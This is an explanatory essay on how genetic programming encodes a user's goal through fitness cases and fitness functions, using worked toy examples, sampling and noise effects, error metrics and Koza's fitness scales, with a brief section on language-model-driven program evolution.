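# Specifying a good program in genetic programming with fitness cases and fitness functions

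## How genetic programming works and where its goal is written down

Genetic programming (GP) is a search method that breeds computer programs. A GP system starts with a population of random programs, runs each one, scores how well it did, and builds new programs from pieces of the better scorers. It repeats this cycle until a program scores well enough or the allotted time runs out. The user writes the scoring method, usually a set of inputs with the desired output for each and a rule that turns a program's mistakes into a number. The user doesn't write the program itself and need not know in advance what form it will take. Engineers and scientists have applied GP to many problems, including curve fitting, circuit design and industrial process control. Poli, Langdon and McPhee (2008), in *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming*, warn that GP can never guarantee a result because the process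 is random.

### Programs as trees

Most GP systems store a program as a tree. In the tree for max(x + x, x + 3·y), the operation max is at the root, each sum is a branch below it, and the leaves are x, y and the number 3. GP researchers call the leaves terminals and the operations functions. Together they make up the primitive set, from which the system can build candidate programs, meaning the individual programs in the population. The choice of primitives depends on the problem. Arithmetic is enough for many formulas, while a floor-mopping robot needs instructions such as move, turn and swish the mop.

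Trees are convenient because the system can replace any branch with another and still have a program that runs. This requires every function to accept any value a branch might return, without crashing. John Koza, the Stanford computer scientist who did most to establish GP, called this property closure. For example, ordinary division fails when the divisor is zero, so GP systems commonly use "protected" division, which returns 1 in that case.

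### The loop

The initial population is random. The usual method, which Koza named ramped half-and-half, extends every branch to a depth limit in half of the trees and lets branches end early in the other half, wherever a terminal is randomly chosen. It uses a range of depth limits so that the trees vary in shape and size. Nearly all of these programs perform very badly, but genetic programming only requires that some perform better than others.

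Next the system runs every program and gives it a score, called its fitness. This score is often a total of errors, so here a lower score is better unless otherwise noted.

The next step is selection, in which the system chooses parents. The most common method is tournament selection, where the system draws a few programs at random and keeps the best of them as a parent. Only the order within the draw matters, not the margin by which a program wins. This prevents one exceptionally good program from producing most of the next generation. A mediocre program still becomes a parent now and then, when it is drawn with worse ones, which helps to keep some variety in the population.

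The system makes children from the parents, mostly by crossover, which copies one parent and replaces a random branch of the copy with a copy of a random branch from the other parent. Mutation uses a single parent and replaces a random branch with a newly generated one. The system also copies some programs unchanged, which is called reproduction. Traditionally, crossover produces about 90% of the children and mutation about 1%, although Poli and colleagues report that an even mixture of the two also seems to work well. The children form the new population, and the system returns to the scoring step.

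Scoring usually takes most of the computing time. Poli and colleagues estimate the total computation in a GP experiment as the product of five numbers: runs, generations, population size, average program size and test inputs. A single run with 500 programs, 50 generations and 21 test inputs requires 525,000 program executions, and doubling the number of inputs doubles that. Adding tests can describe a goal more fully, but the programs in every generation then have to be run on each added test.

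### Five decisions before the run

Once a run has started, the user ordinarily does nothing except perhaps decide when to stop it. Everything the user has to communicate must be in place beforehand. Koza and Poli, in *A Genetic Programming Tutorial*, break the preparation into five steps:

1. Choose the terminals: the program's inputs, constants, and any functions that take no arguments.
2. Choose the functions that can combine them.
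3. Choose the fitness measure.
4. Set the parameters of the run, such as population size and the rates of crossover and mutation.
5. Decide when the run ends and which program counts as its result (normally the best one so far).

The choice of terminals and functions determines which programs are possible. For example, no finite combination of addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, x and the numbers 0, 1 and 2 equals the exponential function, so no scoring rule can make GP return it exactly. GP can at best approximate it closely, which is often good enough.

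Those two choices do not specify which of the possible programs the user wants. In an example from Koza and Poli, a user who has chosen transistors, capacitors and resistors as the parts can evolve an amplifier, a filter or a voltage reference from them. The fitness measure sets the goal, giving good scores to circuits that boost a signal when the user wants an amplifier and to circuits that remove certain frequencies when the user wants a filter.

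In most applications, nearly all of what the user wants has to enter the search through the fitness measure, but other choices can also express part of the goal. A designer can rewrite a robot's forward instruction so that it does nothing when the move would damage the robot, which rules out one kind of bad behaviour without any scoring. Koza and Poli also describe the run parameters and the stopping rule as administrative. That seems right for population size, but it seems to understate the role of the stopping rule, because the threshold for ending a run sets how much error the user will accept.

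### Goal, specification and score

A fitness case is one situation in which the system tests a program. Usually it is an input paired with the desired output, but it can also be a starting position for a robot or an initial state of a machine that the program must control. The fitness function is the rule that turns a program's behaviour over all the cases into a score. It might add up errors, count correct classifications, or measure the fuel a controller burns before it reaches a target state. In many practical problems it combines several conflicting quantities, such as speed and accuracy. The evaluator is the code that runs the programs and applies the fitness function.

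The *intended goal* is what the user wants the program to do, whether or not anyone has written it down. The *written specification* is what the GP system has to work with, chiefly the fitness cases and the fitness function. The *score* is the number a program receives when the evaluator runs it. Selection depends only on the score, so if the specification describes the goal badly, the search will still move towards better scores. It may end with a program that is useless to the user or that owes its score to a flaw in the evaluator (an exploit).

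### A run small enough to check by hand

Poli and colleagues illustrate this with a toy run whose goal is an expression that matches x² + x + 1 for x between −1 and +1. The terminals are x and random constants between −5 and +5, and the functions are addition, subtraction, multiplication and protected division. These are enough to build the target expression.

A program is usually scored by its error at a number of points, because for most problems of this kind nobody can analytically calculate the exact area between its curve and the target curve. This example uses 21 points, called fitness cases, at x = −1.0, −0.9 and so on up to 1.0. The fitness function adds up the absolute errors at these points. The run stops when a program's total is below 0.1, an average error of less than 0.005 per case.

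The population has only four programs, whereas a real run would have hundreds or thousands. The randomly generated programs are equivalent to x + 1, x² + 1, the constant 2, and x. For x + 1, the error at each point is x², and the 21 errors sum to 7.7. For x² + 1, the error at each point is the absolute value of x, and the sum is 11.0. The total error is 17.98 for the constant 2 and 28.7 for x. The best of the four is therefore a straight line, even though the target and x² + 1 are both parabolas.

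To make the next generation, the system copies x + 1 unchanged. It mutates the constant 2, represented by the tree 2 + 0, by replacing the 2 with a random branch, x divided by x. That branch always equals 1 (protected division returns 1 at x = 0), so the mutant is the constant 1, and its score improves from 17.98 to 11.0. One crossover, between x + 1 and x, produces x again. The other takes the tree for x² + 1, written as 1 + x·x, and replaces the first x of the product with the branch x + 1 from the other parent. The child is 1 + (x + 1)·x, which equals x² + x + 1. It scores 0, and the run ends.

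| Program | Origin | Error at x = −1 | Error at x = 0 | Error at x = 0.5 | Error at x = 1 | Sum over all 21 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + 1 | random start | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 7.7 |
| x² + 1 | random start | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 11.0 |
| 2 | random start | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 17.98 |
| x | random start | 2 | 1 | 1.25 | 2 | 28.7 |
| 1 | mutation of 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 2 | 11.0 |
| x² + x + 1 | crossover of x² + 1 and x + 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

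Poli and colleagues chose the random events to make the example come out well, and they say that a perfect answer after one generation is not typical. But the arithmetic is correct, and it shows a limit of the score. The programs x² + 1 and 1 both score 11.0, although their errors follow different patterns. The constant is exactly right at x = −1 and x = 0 and badly wrong at x = 1, while the errors of x² + 1 are the same size on both sides of zero. Only x² + 1 contains the squared term that the target needs. The total doesn't reflect these differences, so selection treats the two programs as equals. Squaring the errors before adding them would give the programs different scores.

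The winning score of 0 shows only that the program matches the target at 21 points. Suppose someone added to the correct formula the product of 21 factors, (x + 1.0), (x + 0.9) and so on down to (x − 1.0). At each fitness case, one of the factors is zero, so in exact arithmetic the new program would also score 0. At x = 2, however, it returns about 731,000, where the target gives 7. A run is unlikely to produce this program, and the stated range stops at 1 anyway. Whether the program would count as a failure depends on whether the user's intended goal includes x = 2, which the 21 cases don't specify.

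### From Koza's report to language models

Koza described the method in a Stanford technical report in 1990 and at much greater length in his 1992 book *Genetic Programming*. Others had evolved programs before him, including Nichael Cramer, who published experiments in 1985. GP grew out of the genetic algorithm, which John Holland had developed by 1975 and which typically breeds fixed-length strings that encode solutions. GP breeds programs instead, and the system runs them to measure how good they are. Koza left mutation out of the experiments in his book. Poli and colleagues explain that he wanted to show that GP could work without it and was more than a simple random search. If crossover between selected parents could solve problems without a steady supply of new random code, then selecting parents by their scores was guiding the search.

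In language-model-driven evolution, a more recent approach, a language model writes the new programs and an evaluator scores them. FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues published in 2024, established the approach. Google DeepMind extended it to larger pieces of code in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), and open-source systems such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve followed. FunSearch keeps a database of programs and, as *AgenticEvolve* (2026) describes, puts high-scoring ones in the model's prompt, from which the model writes a new candidate. This replaces the blind swapping of branches with edits by a model that has learned a great deal about code. These systems still depend on a score. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applies AlphaEvolve to mathematical problems, equates the evaluator with the fitness function and notes that the user typically supplies it. According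 to *EvoMaestro* (2026), the approach is limited to problems whose solutions are executable programs that a computer can evaluate safely with a sufficiently reliable metric. A good score is also no easier to interpret than before. It can result from a new algorithm, better-tuned constants or overfitting to the evaluator, among other things, according to *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* by Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026). Writing down the goal is still difficult too. AlphaEvolve accepts a description of the problem in ordinary language, but according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), the experts who worked with it spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions.

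## Choosing the fitness cases

The 21 cases in the toy run stopped at x = 1, so they did not specify what the program should return at x = 2. Any set of fitness cases leaves some outputs unspecified unless it covers every possible input. The user must choose before the run which inputs to cover, and this choice affects which programs can get a perfect score and which imperfect ones become parents.

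### Ways of building a case set

If a program has few possible inputs, the user can include them all as fitness cases. This is common in Boolean problems, where every input and output is true or false, because k inputs have only 2^k combinations. Oltean (2004), in *Solving Even-Parity Problems using Traceless Genetic Programming*, evolved programs for the even-parity function, which returns true when an even number of its inputs are true. The sets of cases ranged from 8 combinations for three inputs to 256 for eight, and a program's score was the number of combinations it got wrong. A score of 0 on a complete set proves the program correct. But each added Boolean input doubles the number of cases. A program that adds two 32-bit integers has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible inputs, far too many to list.

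The problems in Koza's 1992 book, which later researchers often used as standard tests, show how much the number of cases can vary:

| Problem | What one case consists of | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic regression of x⁴ + x³ + x² + x | a value of x between −1 and 1, with the desired output | 20 |
| 6-input Boolean multiplexer | one combination of the inputs, with the desired output | 64 (all of them) |
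| 11-input Boolean multiplexer | one combination of the inputs, with the desired output | 2,048 (all of them) |
| Artificial ant | a complete walk along one trail of food | 1 |

Symbolic regression means finding a formula that matches given numbers. A multiplexer is a kind of switch. In the 11-input version, three address inputs select one of eight data inputs, and the program must return that input's value.

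When it is impossible to list every input, the obvious alternative is a random sample. If a program is wrong on a fraction p of all inputs, it passes N independent random cases with probability (1 − p)^N, so the rarer a mistake is, the more cases it takes to catch it. Suppose the goal is a program that recognises leap years. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except that a century year must also be divisible by 400. The simpler rule "divisible by 4" is wrong in 3 of every 400 years, so a sample of 100 random years would fail to expose it about 47% of the time.

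That calculation applies to a single program written without reference to the cases. A GP run with 500 programs in each of 50 generations scores 25,000 programs. If each were wrong on 1% of inputs, an average of about 164 would pass 500 random cases by luck. Selection makes this worse because it breeds from programs that happen to suit those cases.

A user who knows the calendar can add 1900 and 2000 by hand. A program that only checks divisibility by 4 gets 1900 wrong, and one that rejects every century year gets 2000 wrong. Hand-picked edge cases take little effort to add, but the user has to know where a program might go wrong. A random sample with some hand-picked additions therefore seems a better default than either alone.

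Evenly spaced points, as in the toy run, leave no large gaps in the range of a single input. They become impractical with several inputs, because 21 values for each of five inputs make 4,084,101 combinations. Nicolau, Agapitos and colleagues, in *Guidelines for defining benchmark problems in Genetic Programming* (2015), recommend techniques such as Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each input into as many slices as there are cases and puts exactly one case in each slice. This covers every input's range evenly without needing every combination.

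For a controller, the user can vary the starting situation, for example by placing a robot in several locations, as Poli and colleagues suggest. Koza's artificial ant problem uses only one situation, a winding, broken trail with 89 food pellets. The ant can move, turn, and check whether food is directly ahead, and its score depends on how many pellets it eats within 400 time steps. A program that replayed every move and turn of an ant that ate all 89 would also get a perfect score, although it would never check for food and would fail on almost any other trail. A user who wants an ant that can follow trails in general needs to include several trails with different turns and gaps.

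### Why many programs fit the same cases

For Boolean problems it is possible to count how much an incomplete table leaves open. A table for n inputs has 2^n rows. If N distinct rows serve as fitness cases, a program with a perfect score must give the right answer on those N rows, but it can return either true or false on each of the other 2^n − N. The number of different functions that fit perfectly is therefore

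2^(2^n − N).

With three inputs, six cases leave two rows of the truth table unspecified, so four functions fit the cases. With 11 inputs, 2,000 cases cover almost 98% of the table, but the 48 unspecified rows still allow 2^48 functions, or about 281 trillion, and only one of them is the multiplexer. Each additional case halves the number of functions that fit, so it takes all 2,048 cases to reduce it to one.

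How much this matters depends on how many rows the fitness cases leave open. In the 11-input example, even the worst function that fits all 2,000 cases is wrong on only 48 of 2,048 inputs (2.3%), which some users could accept. With 20 inputs, 2,000 cases would leave more than 99.8% of the table open.

Oltean's system makes this limitation especially clear. It stores only each program's list of outputs on the fitness cases, not the program itself. To combine two parents with AND, it applies AND to their lists entry by entry. A list fully describes a program's function only if the fitness cases cover every possible input. Otherwise, two programs that agreed on every case and differed on every other input would have identical lists. An ordinary GP system would store the two programs separately, but a score based only on their outputs on the fitness cases would still be the same for both.

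For numerical problems, the number of fitting functions is infinite. Take the target of the toy run and add a wave:

x² + x + 1 + c·sin(10πx).

At x = −1.0, −0.9 and so on up to 1.0, the angle 10πx is a whole multiple of π, so the sine is zero. This formula therefore has zero error on all 21 cases, whatever the value of c. At x = 0.05, halfway between two cases, the sine is 1, so the formula is wrong by c, however large c is.

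The wave goes undetected because the cases are evenly spaced and it crosses zero at each one. On 21 random points in the range, its total error would average about 13 times c. Random points don't remove the problem, though, because the earlier method of adding a product of factors works for any finite list of points.

### What decides which fitting program GP finds

A GP run usually returns only one program. If many programs would fit the fitness cases, the result depends on which of them the system can build and which it reaches first.

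The primitive set strongly influences which formulas a run is likely to find. The toy run has no sine function, so it can't produce the wavy formula exactly. Adding sine, a common choice, makes the formula possible but still hard to reach, because the system would have to build the factor 10π, about 31.4, from constants between −5 and 5. Poli and colleagues recommend supplying constants of roughly the right size, since a search usually works better when it doesn't have to construct them. Leaving out large constants therefore makes rapid waves less likely.

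The even-parity problem shows how strongly the primitives can favour one function over another. Oltean used the gates AND, OR, NAND and NOR, and reports that one of Koza's evolved solutions with ordinary GP had 45 nodes for three inputs and another had 149 for four. If the user also supplies XOR (true when its two inputs differ) and XNOR (true when they match), a solution needs only 5 nodes for three inputs and 7 for four. If some rows are then left out of the parity table, GP seems much more likely to find parity itself with XOR and XNOR available, whereas with Oltean's gates it may well reach some other function that agrees on the remaining rows.

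Most GP systems limit the size or depth of trees, which can rule out programs that merely list the right answer for each case. The recorded ant, for instance, needs about 144 forward moves, plus turns, to reach all the pellets, so a limit of 100 nodes would exclude it. But a preference for small programs can also favour a wrong one. If the cases contain no century years, "divisible by 4" fits them perfectly and is shorter than the full leap-year rule.

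Random choices during a run determine any behavior that the fitness cases leave open. A run normally stops at the first program that meets its threshold, and a run with different random choices may stop at a different program. If programs from several runs fit the same cases but disagree on a new input, the cases don't determine the output for that input.

### How the choice of cases changes the ranking

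The choice of cases also affects the search long before any program fits them all. In the toy run, the straight line x + 1 scored better than the parabola x² + 1. The line's error at each point is x², and the parabola's is |x|. Between −1 and 1, x² is never larger than |x|, so the line does at least as well at every case. Outside that range, the parabola does better.

| Fitness cases | Total error of x + 1 | Total error of x² + 1 | Better program |
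|---|---|---|---|
| 21 points from −1 to 1 | 7.7 | 11.0 | x + 1 |
| The same 21 points plus −2 and 2 | 15.7 | 15.0 | x² + 1 |
| The integers from −3 to 3 | 28 | 12 | x² + 1 |

Adding two cases reverses the ranking of the two programs, even though the programs and the target formula stay the same. The program x² + 1, which supplied the squared term for the winning program in the toy run, would have had a better chance of becoming a parent with the two added cases.

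The density of cases in a region also affects how much that region counts toward fitness. In a plain total, every case counts equally, so a region with 90 of 100 cases provides 90% of the terms. If a user tests a heating controller on 90 mild days and 10 freezing ones, a small improvement on every mild day can outweigh a serious failure in the cold. Sampling days in proportion to how often they occur makes sense if the user cares about average performance, but a user who cares most about freezing days needs more of them in the set.

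### What happened when researchers varied the sample

Nicolau and colleagues tested how the number of fitness cases affects GP on 21 target functions. For each function, they drew training sets of 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 cases from inputs between −5 and 5, both with and without noise in the desired outputs. They ran GP 100 times on each set, with 500 programs and 50 generations, and evaluated the results on 50,000 cases not used in evolution. They also compared GP with a constant equal to the average output in the training set.

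The table gives the median error on the unseen cases for six of the functions. The error is mean squared error, the average of the squared mistakes, so values are comparable only within a row.

| Target function | 50 cases | 1,000 cases | 50 noisy cases | 1,000 noisy cases | Constant (from 1,000 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/(2 + x₁² + x₂²) | 5.98 | 0.279 | 130 | 0.285 | 0.447 |
| (x₁ − 3)(x₂ − 3) + 2 sin((x₁ − 4)(x₂ − 4)) | 15.6 | 8.12 | 3,226 | 9.74 | 219 |
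| x₁³/5 + x₂³/2 − x₂ − x₁ | 39.6 | 31.4 | 2,643 | 34.9 | 497 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅ | 50,940 | 10,870 | 253,961 | 13,739 | 40,800 |
| 6 sin(x₁) cos(x₂) | 0.284 | 0.520 | 3.77 | 0.386 | 9.03 |
| 2 − 2.1 cos(9.8x₁) sin(1.3x₅) | 1.364 | 1.074 | 1.509 | 1.078 | 1.064 |

More cases nearly always helped. For the first function, 50 cases produced programs that were typically much worse than the constant, while 1,000 produced better ones. The results also varied less between runs, with the middle half spanning 95 units of error with 50 cases and 0.108 with 1,000. With the smaller set, a program's behaviour on new inputs therefore depended heavily on which run produced it. The function 6 sin(x₁) cos(x₂) was an exception. Its median error was lower with 50 clean cases than with 1,000, but the difference was small compared with the variation between runs.

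The last function in the table was difficult at every sample size. Its outputs are never extreme (they stay between −0.1 and 4.1), but it completes about 16 full waves as x₁ goes from −5 to 5, so 50 cases provide only about three per wave. Three of the five inputs also have no effect on the output. Even with 1,000 cases, the constant did slightly better than the median GP program.

Some targets produce outputs so extreme that a sample can't represent them. One function in the study divides tangents by one another. In 50,000 samples, its median was 32 and the middle half of the values spanned about 6, but the largest value was about 251 million. Whether a small training set contains one of these extremes is mostly luck. With 50 cases, GP reduced the training error by a median of 92% from the best of the initial population, yet the evolved programs' error on unseen cases was practically the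 same as the constant's. On another target with tangents, 48% of the programs evolved from 50 clean cases returned infinity on at least one unseen input, compared with 4% of those evolved from 1,000.

Nicolau and colleagues conclude that designers of artificial test problems should avoid functions known to be highly irregular, because most learning methods rely on similar inputs having similar outputs. A user with a real problem can't choose a smoother target, but can check for irregularity before the run by drawing several samples and comparing the spread of their desired outputs. When Nicolau and colleagues drew 1,000 samples of 50 cases each, the spread was similar across most samples of 6 sin(x₁) cos(x₂) but varied enormously across samples of the tangent function.

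### Noise and wrong answers

Desired outputs often come from measurements or human judgement, so some will be inaccurate. The noise in the study was severe, with an average size equal to the target function's average distance from its median. For the first function in the table, it raised the median error from 5.98 to 130 with 50 cases, but only from 0.279 to 0.285 with 1,000, probably because a program can fit the errors in 50 cases much more easily than those in 1,000. On a few functions, noisy outputs in a large sample led to slightly better programs. Nicolau and colleagues suggest that the noise may have prevented overfitting, in which a program does well on the cases used in evolution but badly on other inputs.

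Noise also affects when the run should stop. If the 21 outputs in the toy run were off by 0.05 on average, the correct formula would score about 1.05 and miss the run's threshold of 0.1. Any program that met the threshold would have to reproduce most of the noise. A user who knows roughly how noisy the outputs are can set the threshold accordingly.

A single wrong output can cause a different problem. Suppose the user accidentally enters 10 instead of 1 as the desired output at x = 0. The correct formula now scores 9. It still beats x + 1, which scores 16.7, but another program can do better:

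x² + x + 1 + 9·(1 − x·(1/x)).

For any x other than 0, x·(1/x) is 1 and the added term is 0. At x = 0, protected division returns 1 for 1/x, so x·(1/x) is 0 and the added term is 9. This program matches the typing error exactly and, apart from rounding, scores 0. The toy run has all the primitives needed to build it. So if a run ends with a program that treats one input as a strange exception, it is worth checking the desired output for that input before concluding that GP has discovered something.

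No program can fit contradictory cases perfectly. If two cases have the same input and desired outputs of 3 and 5, every answer from 3 to 5 has a total absolute error of 2. The user has to correct one of the outputs or add an input that explains the difference.

### Unbalanced cases

When most cases have the same desired answer, a program can score well by always returning it. The calendar's full 400-year cycle has 97 leap years and 303 ordinary ones, so a program that always answers "not a leap year" is right for 303 years, or about 76%. A program that answers "leap year" for every even year has found part of the correct rule, since every leap year is even, but it is right for only 297. Selecting programs by their number of errors would therefore favor the constant. Constants are also among the simplest programs to build, so they can appear in the first generation and displace more promising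 candidates.

The user can correct this by choosing equal numbers of leap years and ordinary years. With 100 of each, the constant is wrong 100 times and the even-year program is wrong about 34 times. The complete tables for parity and the multiplexer don't need this correction because exactly half of their rows are true.

A drawback of balancing is that the score no longer reflects how often the program would be wrong in use. A program that misclassifies 10% of leap years and one that misclassifies 10% of ordinary years have the same expected error on the balanced set, but over the real calendar the first is wrong 2.4% of the time and the second 7.6%. Including equal numbers of each answer also doesn't guarantee that every exception appears. Only 3 of the 303 ordinary years are century years, so a random sample of 100 ordinary years could easily contain none. Checking that the set has cases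 for each known exception, as well as for each answer, is therefore useful.

### The cost of more cases

In the setup that Nicolau and colleagues used, a run with 50 cases requires 1.25 million program executions, and one with 1,000 cases requires 25 million. For the reciprocal function in the first row of the results, the runs with 50 cases produced programs that were worse than a constant, while those with 1,000 cases produced useful ones. Extending the 50-case run from 50 generations to 1,000 would take about as many executions as using 1,000 cases, but the search would spend them fitting the same 50 points. Poli and colleagues also report that the most productive search usually happens within the first 10 to 50 generations. So if the desired outputs are easy to obtain, more cases look like a better use of computation than more generations.

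Testing programs on complete tables eventually takes too much computation. Parity with 22 inputs has 4,194,304 cases, so a run with 500 programs and 50 generations would need about 105 billion executions. Poli and colleagues suggest using a subset when there is this much data, but recommend using all the data when little is available. Some algorithms change the subset during the run.

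## Scoring a program against its cases

To score a program with numerical outputs, the evaluator first subtracts the desired output from the actual one on each case. It then has to remove the sign of each error, usually by taking the absolute value or by squaring, because positive and negative errors can cancel when added. For example, the program x² + 1 from the toy run is too high by 1 at x = −1 and too low by 1 at x = 1. If the evaluator added its 21 signed errors, the total would be zero, a perfect score for a wrong program. The line x + 1 would get −7.7, which is even lower.

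### Four ways to combine errors

If pᵢ is the program's output on case i and yᵢ is the desired output, four common scores are:

- summed absolute error: Σ|pᵢ − yᵢ|
- summed squared error: Σ(pᵢ − yᵢ)²
- largest error: the maximum of |pᵢ − yᵢ| over all cases
- hits: the number of cases where |pᵢ − yᵢ| is no more than a tolerance t (higher is better)

Summed absolute error treats one miss of 10 the same as ten misses of 1. Summed squared error is 100 for the single miss and 10 for the ten small ones, so it favours programs that are slightly wrong everywhere over programs that are badly wrong once. Scoring by the largest error suits a user with a hard limit, such as a temperature that must never be off by more than two degrees. However, a program that improves on every case except its worst one gets the same score as before. Counting hits doesn't measure how far off a wrong answer is. Dividing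 a total by the number of cases, or taking its square root, changes the scores but not the ranking of the programs.

The typing error from the previous section (10 instead of 1 at x = 0) shows how much the choice can matter. The table compares the correct formula with two versions of it that give values too high at every point.

| Score | x² + x + 1 | The same plus 0.43 | The same plus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
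| Summed absolute error | **9** | 17.2 | 94.5 |
| Summed squared error | 81 | **77.1** | 425.3 |
| Largest error | 9 | 8.57 | **4.5** |
| Hits within 0.01 | **20** | 0 | 0 |

The correct formula still scores best under absolute error and hits. Under squared error, a formula that is wrong on every case scores better, because a small shift everywhere reduces the one huge square. When the score is the largest error, the best shift is half the size of the typing error. If the desired outputs may contain gross mistakes, absolute error looks safer, while squared error makes sense if the outputs are reliable and large misses do serious harm.

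The choice also breaks the tie in the toy run between x² + 1 and the constant 1, which both had a total absolute error of 11.0. The parabola has the lower squared error, 7.70 against 12.77, but the constant has more hits within 0.01, two against one.

### Scales that run in opposite directions

Koza's 1992 book uses four scales for fitness. *Raw fitness* is in the problem's own units, such as the number of pellets the artificial ant eats. *Standardized fitness* converts raw fitness to a scale where lower is better and 0 is best. For the ant, it is 89 minus the number of pellets eaten. *Adjusted fitness* is 1/(1 + s), where s is the standardized fitness, so it runs from just above 0 to 1, and higher is better. *Normalized fitness* is a program's adjusted fitness divided by the population's total, so the values add up to 1.

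Some fitness scores are better when lower and others when higher, partly because errors fall toward zero as a program improves, while winnings rise. The method of selection also matters. In fitness-proportionate selection, also called roulette-wheel selection, a program's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score. If the score were an error, the worst program would have the best chance. Gepsoft's *Choosing the Fitness Function*, part of the documentation for a commercial program-evolution package, gives this as the reason for converting mean squared error to a scale from 0 to 1,000, with 1,000 as the ideal. Tournament selection works with either kind of score, provided the system is configured for the right one.

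Poli and colleagues specify roulette-wheel selection for the toy run. With Koza's scales, x + 1 would have a 40% chance of being picked on each draw, and x, the worst program, would have a 12% chance. These chances depend on the units. If the evaluator averaged the 21 errors instead of adding them, the programs would rank in the same order, but the chances would become 31% and 18%. Averaging would not change the chances under tournament selection.

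The two directions are easy to mix up. *Class KozaFitness*, a page of documentation for the Java library ECJ, describes a class that stores standardized fitness but prints adjusted fitness. Its setFitness() method takes the standardized score, while fitness() returns the adjusted one, and the documentation tells programmers to use a more clearly named method instead of setFitness(). If a programmer used setFitness() and fitness() to copy scores from one population to another, the recorded error of the program x would change from 28.7 to 0.034 and that of x + 1 from 7.7 to 0.115, so the worst of the four programs would rank first.

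A reversed score usually shows up quickly. The top-ranked program's error grows from one generation to the next, often to enormous values, because programs can produce large errors by multiplying large numbers together. On a Boolean problem, the run may end with a program that is wrong on every case because it computes the negation of the desired function. A user can catch the mistake before the run by scoring one program known to be right and one known to be bad.

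### The four example programs rescored

The table shows how the four random programs that started the toy run score on each of these scales. The adjusted and normalized values are calculated from summed absolute error.

| Program | Summed absolute error | Summed squared error | Largest error | Hits within 0.01 | Adjusted fitness | Normalized fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + 1 | 7.7 | 5.07 | 1 | 3 | 0.115 | 0.40 |
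| x² + 1 | 11.0 | 7.70 | 1 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 17.98 | 18.37 | 1.25 | 0 | 0.053 | 0.19 |
| x | 28.7 | 41.47 | 2 | 0 | 0.034 | 0.12 |

Both summed errors rank all four programs in the same order. The first two programs have the same largest error, and the last two have the same number of hits, although the constant 2 is much closer to the target than x is. Early in a run, when nearly every program is bad, a count of hits would give most of the population a score of 0, and selection among those programs would be random, which is the main argument against selecting on a coarse score. Hits are still useful for reporting a result or deciding when to stop, and many GP systems record them alongside the error for these purposes. The ECJ documentation describes them as a tradition of Koza's style of GP and calls them "not very useful".

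The program x + 1 might not even get all 3 hits, because two of them have an error of exactly 0.01, and rounding in the computer's arithmetic can push such an error just over the limit. A tolerance of 0.011 would avoid the problem.

### Setting a tolerance and giving partial credit

A wider tolerance can make hits more informative, up to a point. With a tolerance of 0.35, the four programs score 11, 7, 3 and 0, so they can all be ranked. With a tolerance of 1.1, they score 21, 21, 14 and 7. A straight line and a parabola with a missing term both get the maximum score, so there would be no reason to continue the run.

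Ferreira (2001), in *Gene Expression Programming*, describes the same trade-off in her own variant of GP, which stores programs as fixed-length strings. If the tolerance is too narrow, populations evolve very slowly and fail to find a correct solution. If it is too broad, many programs reach the maximum score while still far from good. Her remedy is to set a broad limit, such as a relative error of 20%, and to give partial credit within it. With M as the limit, the score is

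Σ(M − |pᵢ − yᵢ|),

or the same with relative errors in place of absolute ones. Higher is better here, and a perfect program scores M times the number of cases. With M = 2, the four example programs score 34.3, 31.0, 24.0 and 13.3 out of 42. This is simply 42 minus the summed absolute error, so the order is the one in the table. The broad limit lets poor programs into the race, and a better program still gains from every improvement.

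Relative error needs care when desired outputs are near zero. A miss of 0.1 is a 10% error if the desired output is 1 and a 1,000% error if it is 0.01. Relative error is undefined if the desired output is 0, as Gepsoft notes, so the evaluator needs a separate rule for that case.

On Boolean problems each case can only be right or wrong, so a program's score is normally the number of cases it gets right. A middling score means little, because a program that guesses gets about half of the cases right. Ferreira therefore recommends giving a token score of 1 to any program below a cut-off between 50% and 75%. She considers this unimportant for functions of two to five inputs but useful for harder ones. However, all programs below the cut-off get the same score, so a high cut-off again makes it difficult to rank weak programs. If nearly all of the first generation falls below the cut-off, a lower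 one seems better.

### Answers that are not numbers

If the output is a string or a list, requiring an exact match only counts the cases a program gets right. A common alternative is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the program's output into the correct one. A program that returns "color" when the correct output is "colour" is one edit away, so it gets most of the credit.

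For sorting, distance can reflect how far out of place each value is. *Toward Measuring the Scaling of Genetic Programming* (2011) tested each program on three shuffled lists of 10, 30 and 50 values. The evaluator added up the differences between the value at each position and the value that belonged there. On the list of 10, a program that leaves only 1 and 2 swapped scores 2, and one that leaves only 1 and 10 swapped scores 18. An exact match would count both as failures. But a program that sorts perfectly in descending order scores 50, the worst possible, while one that leaves the list shuffled averages 33. The experiment also measured each list's distance from perfect descending order, which makes such a program easy to recognise.

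The deeper difficulty is that similar programs can produce very different outputs. Mandal, Anderson and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Fitness Functions for Machine Programming*, argue that edit distance often gives wildly wrong estimates for this reason. Their example of a target program has four steps: keep the positive numbers, double them, sort them and reverse the list. Here is the edit distance to the desired output, [20, 10, 6, 4], for programs that contain the first few of these steps:

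| Steps completed | Output | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| none | [−2, 10, 3, −4, 5, 2] | 5 |
| keep positives | [10, 3, 5, 2] | 4 |
| and double | [20, 6, 10, 4] | 2 |
| and sort | [4, 6, 10, 20] | 4 |
| and reverse | [20, 10, 6, 4] | 0 |

Adding the correct third step doubles the distance. A program with three of the four steps right now scores the same as one that returns an empty list, and selection would favour the two-step program over it. More test inputs wouldn't reliably help, since the sorted list is backwards every time. (Program repair, where each test usually just passes or fails, has an even flatter score.)

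### Crashes and endless loops

A program that crashes on a case has no output to compare. The protected operations described earlier prevent this by returning a default value. Poli and colleagues point out that returning 1 for division by zero also means the system can always build the constant 1 as x/x. However, the evolved formula is correct only with the same protected division. For example, if the user copies x² + x + x/x into a spreadsheet, it will fail at x = 0.

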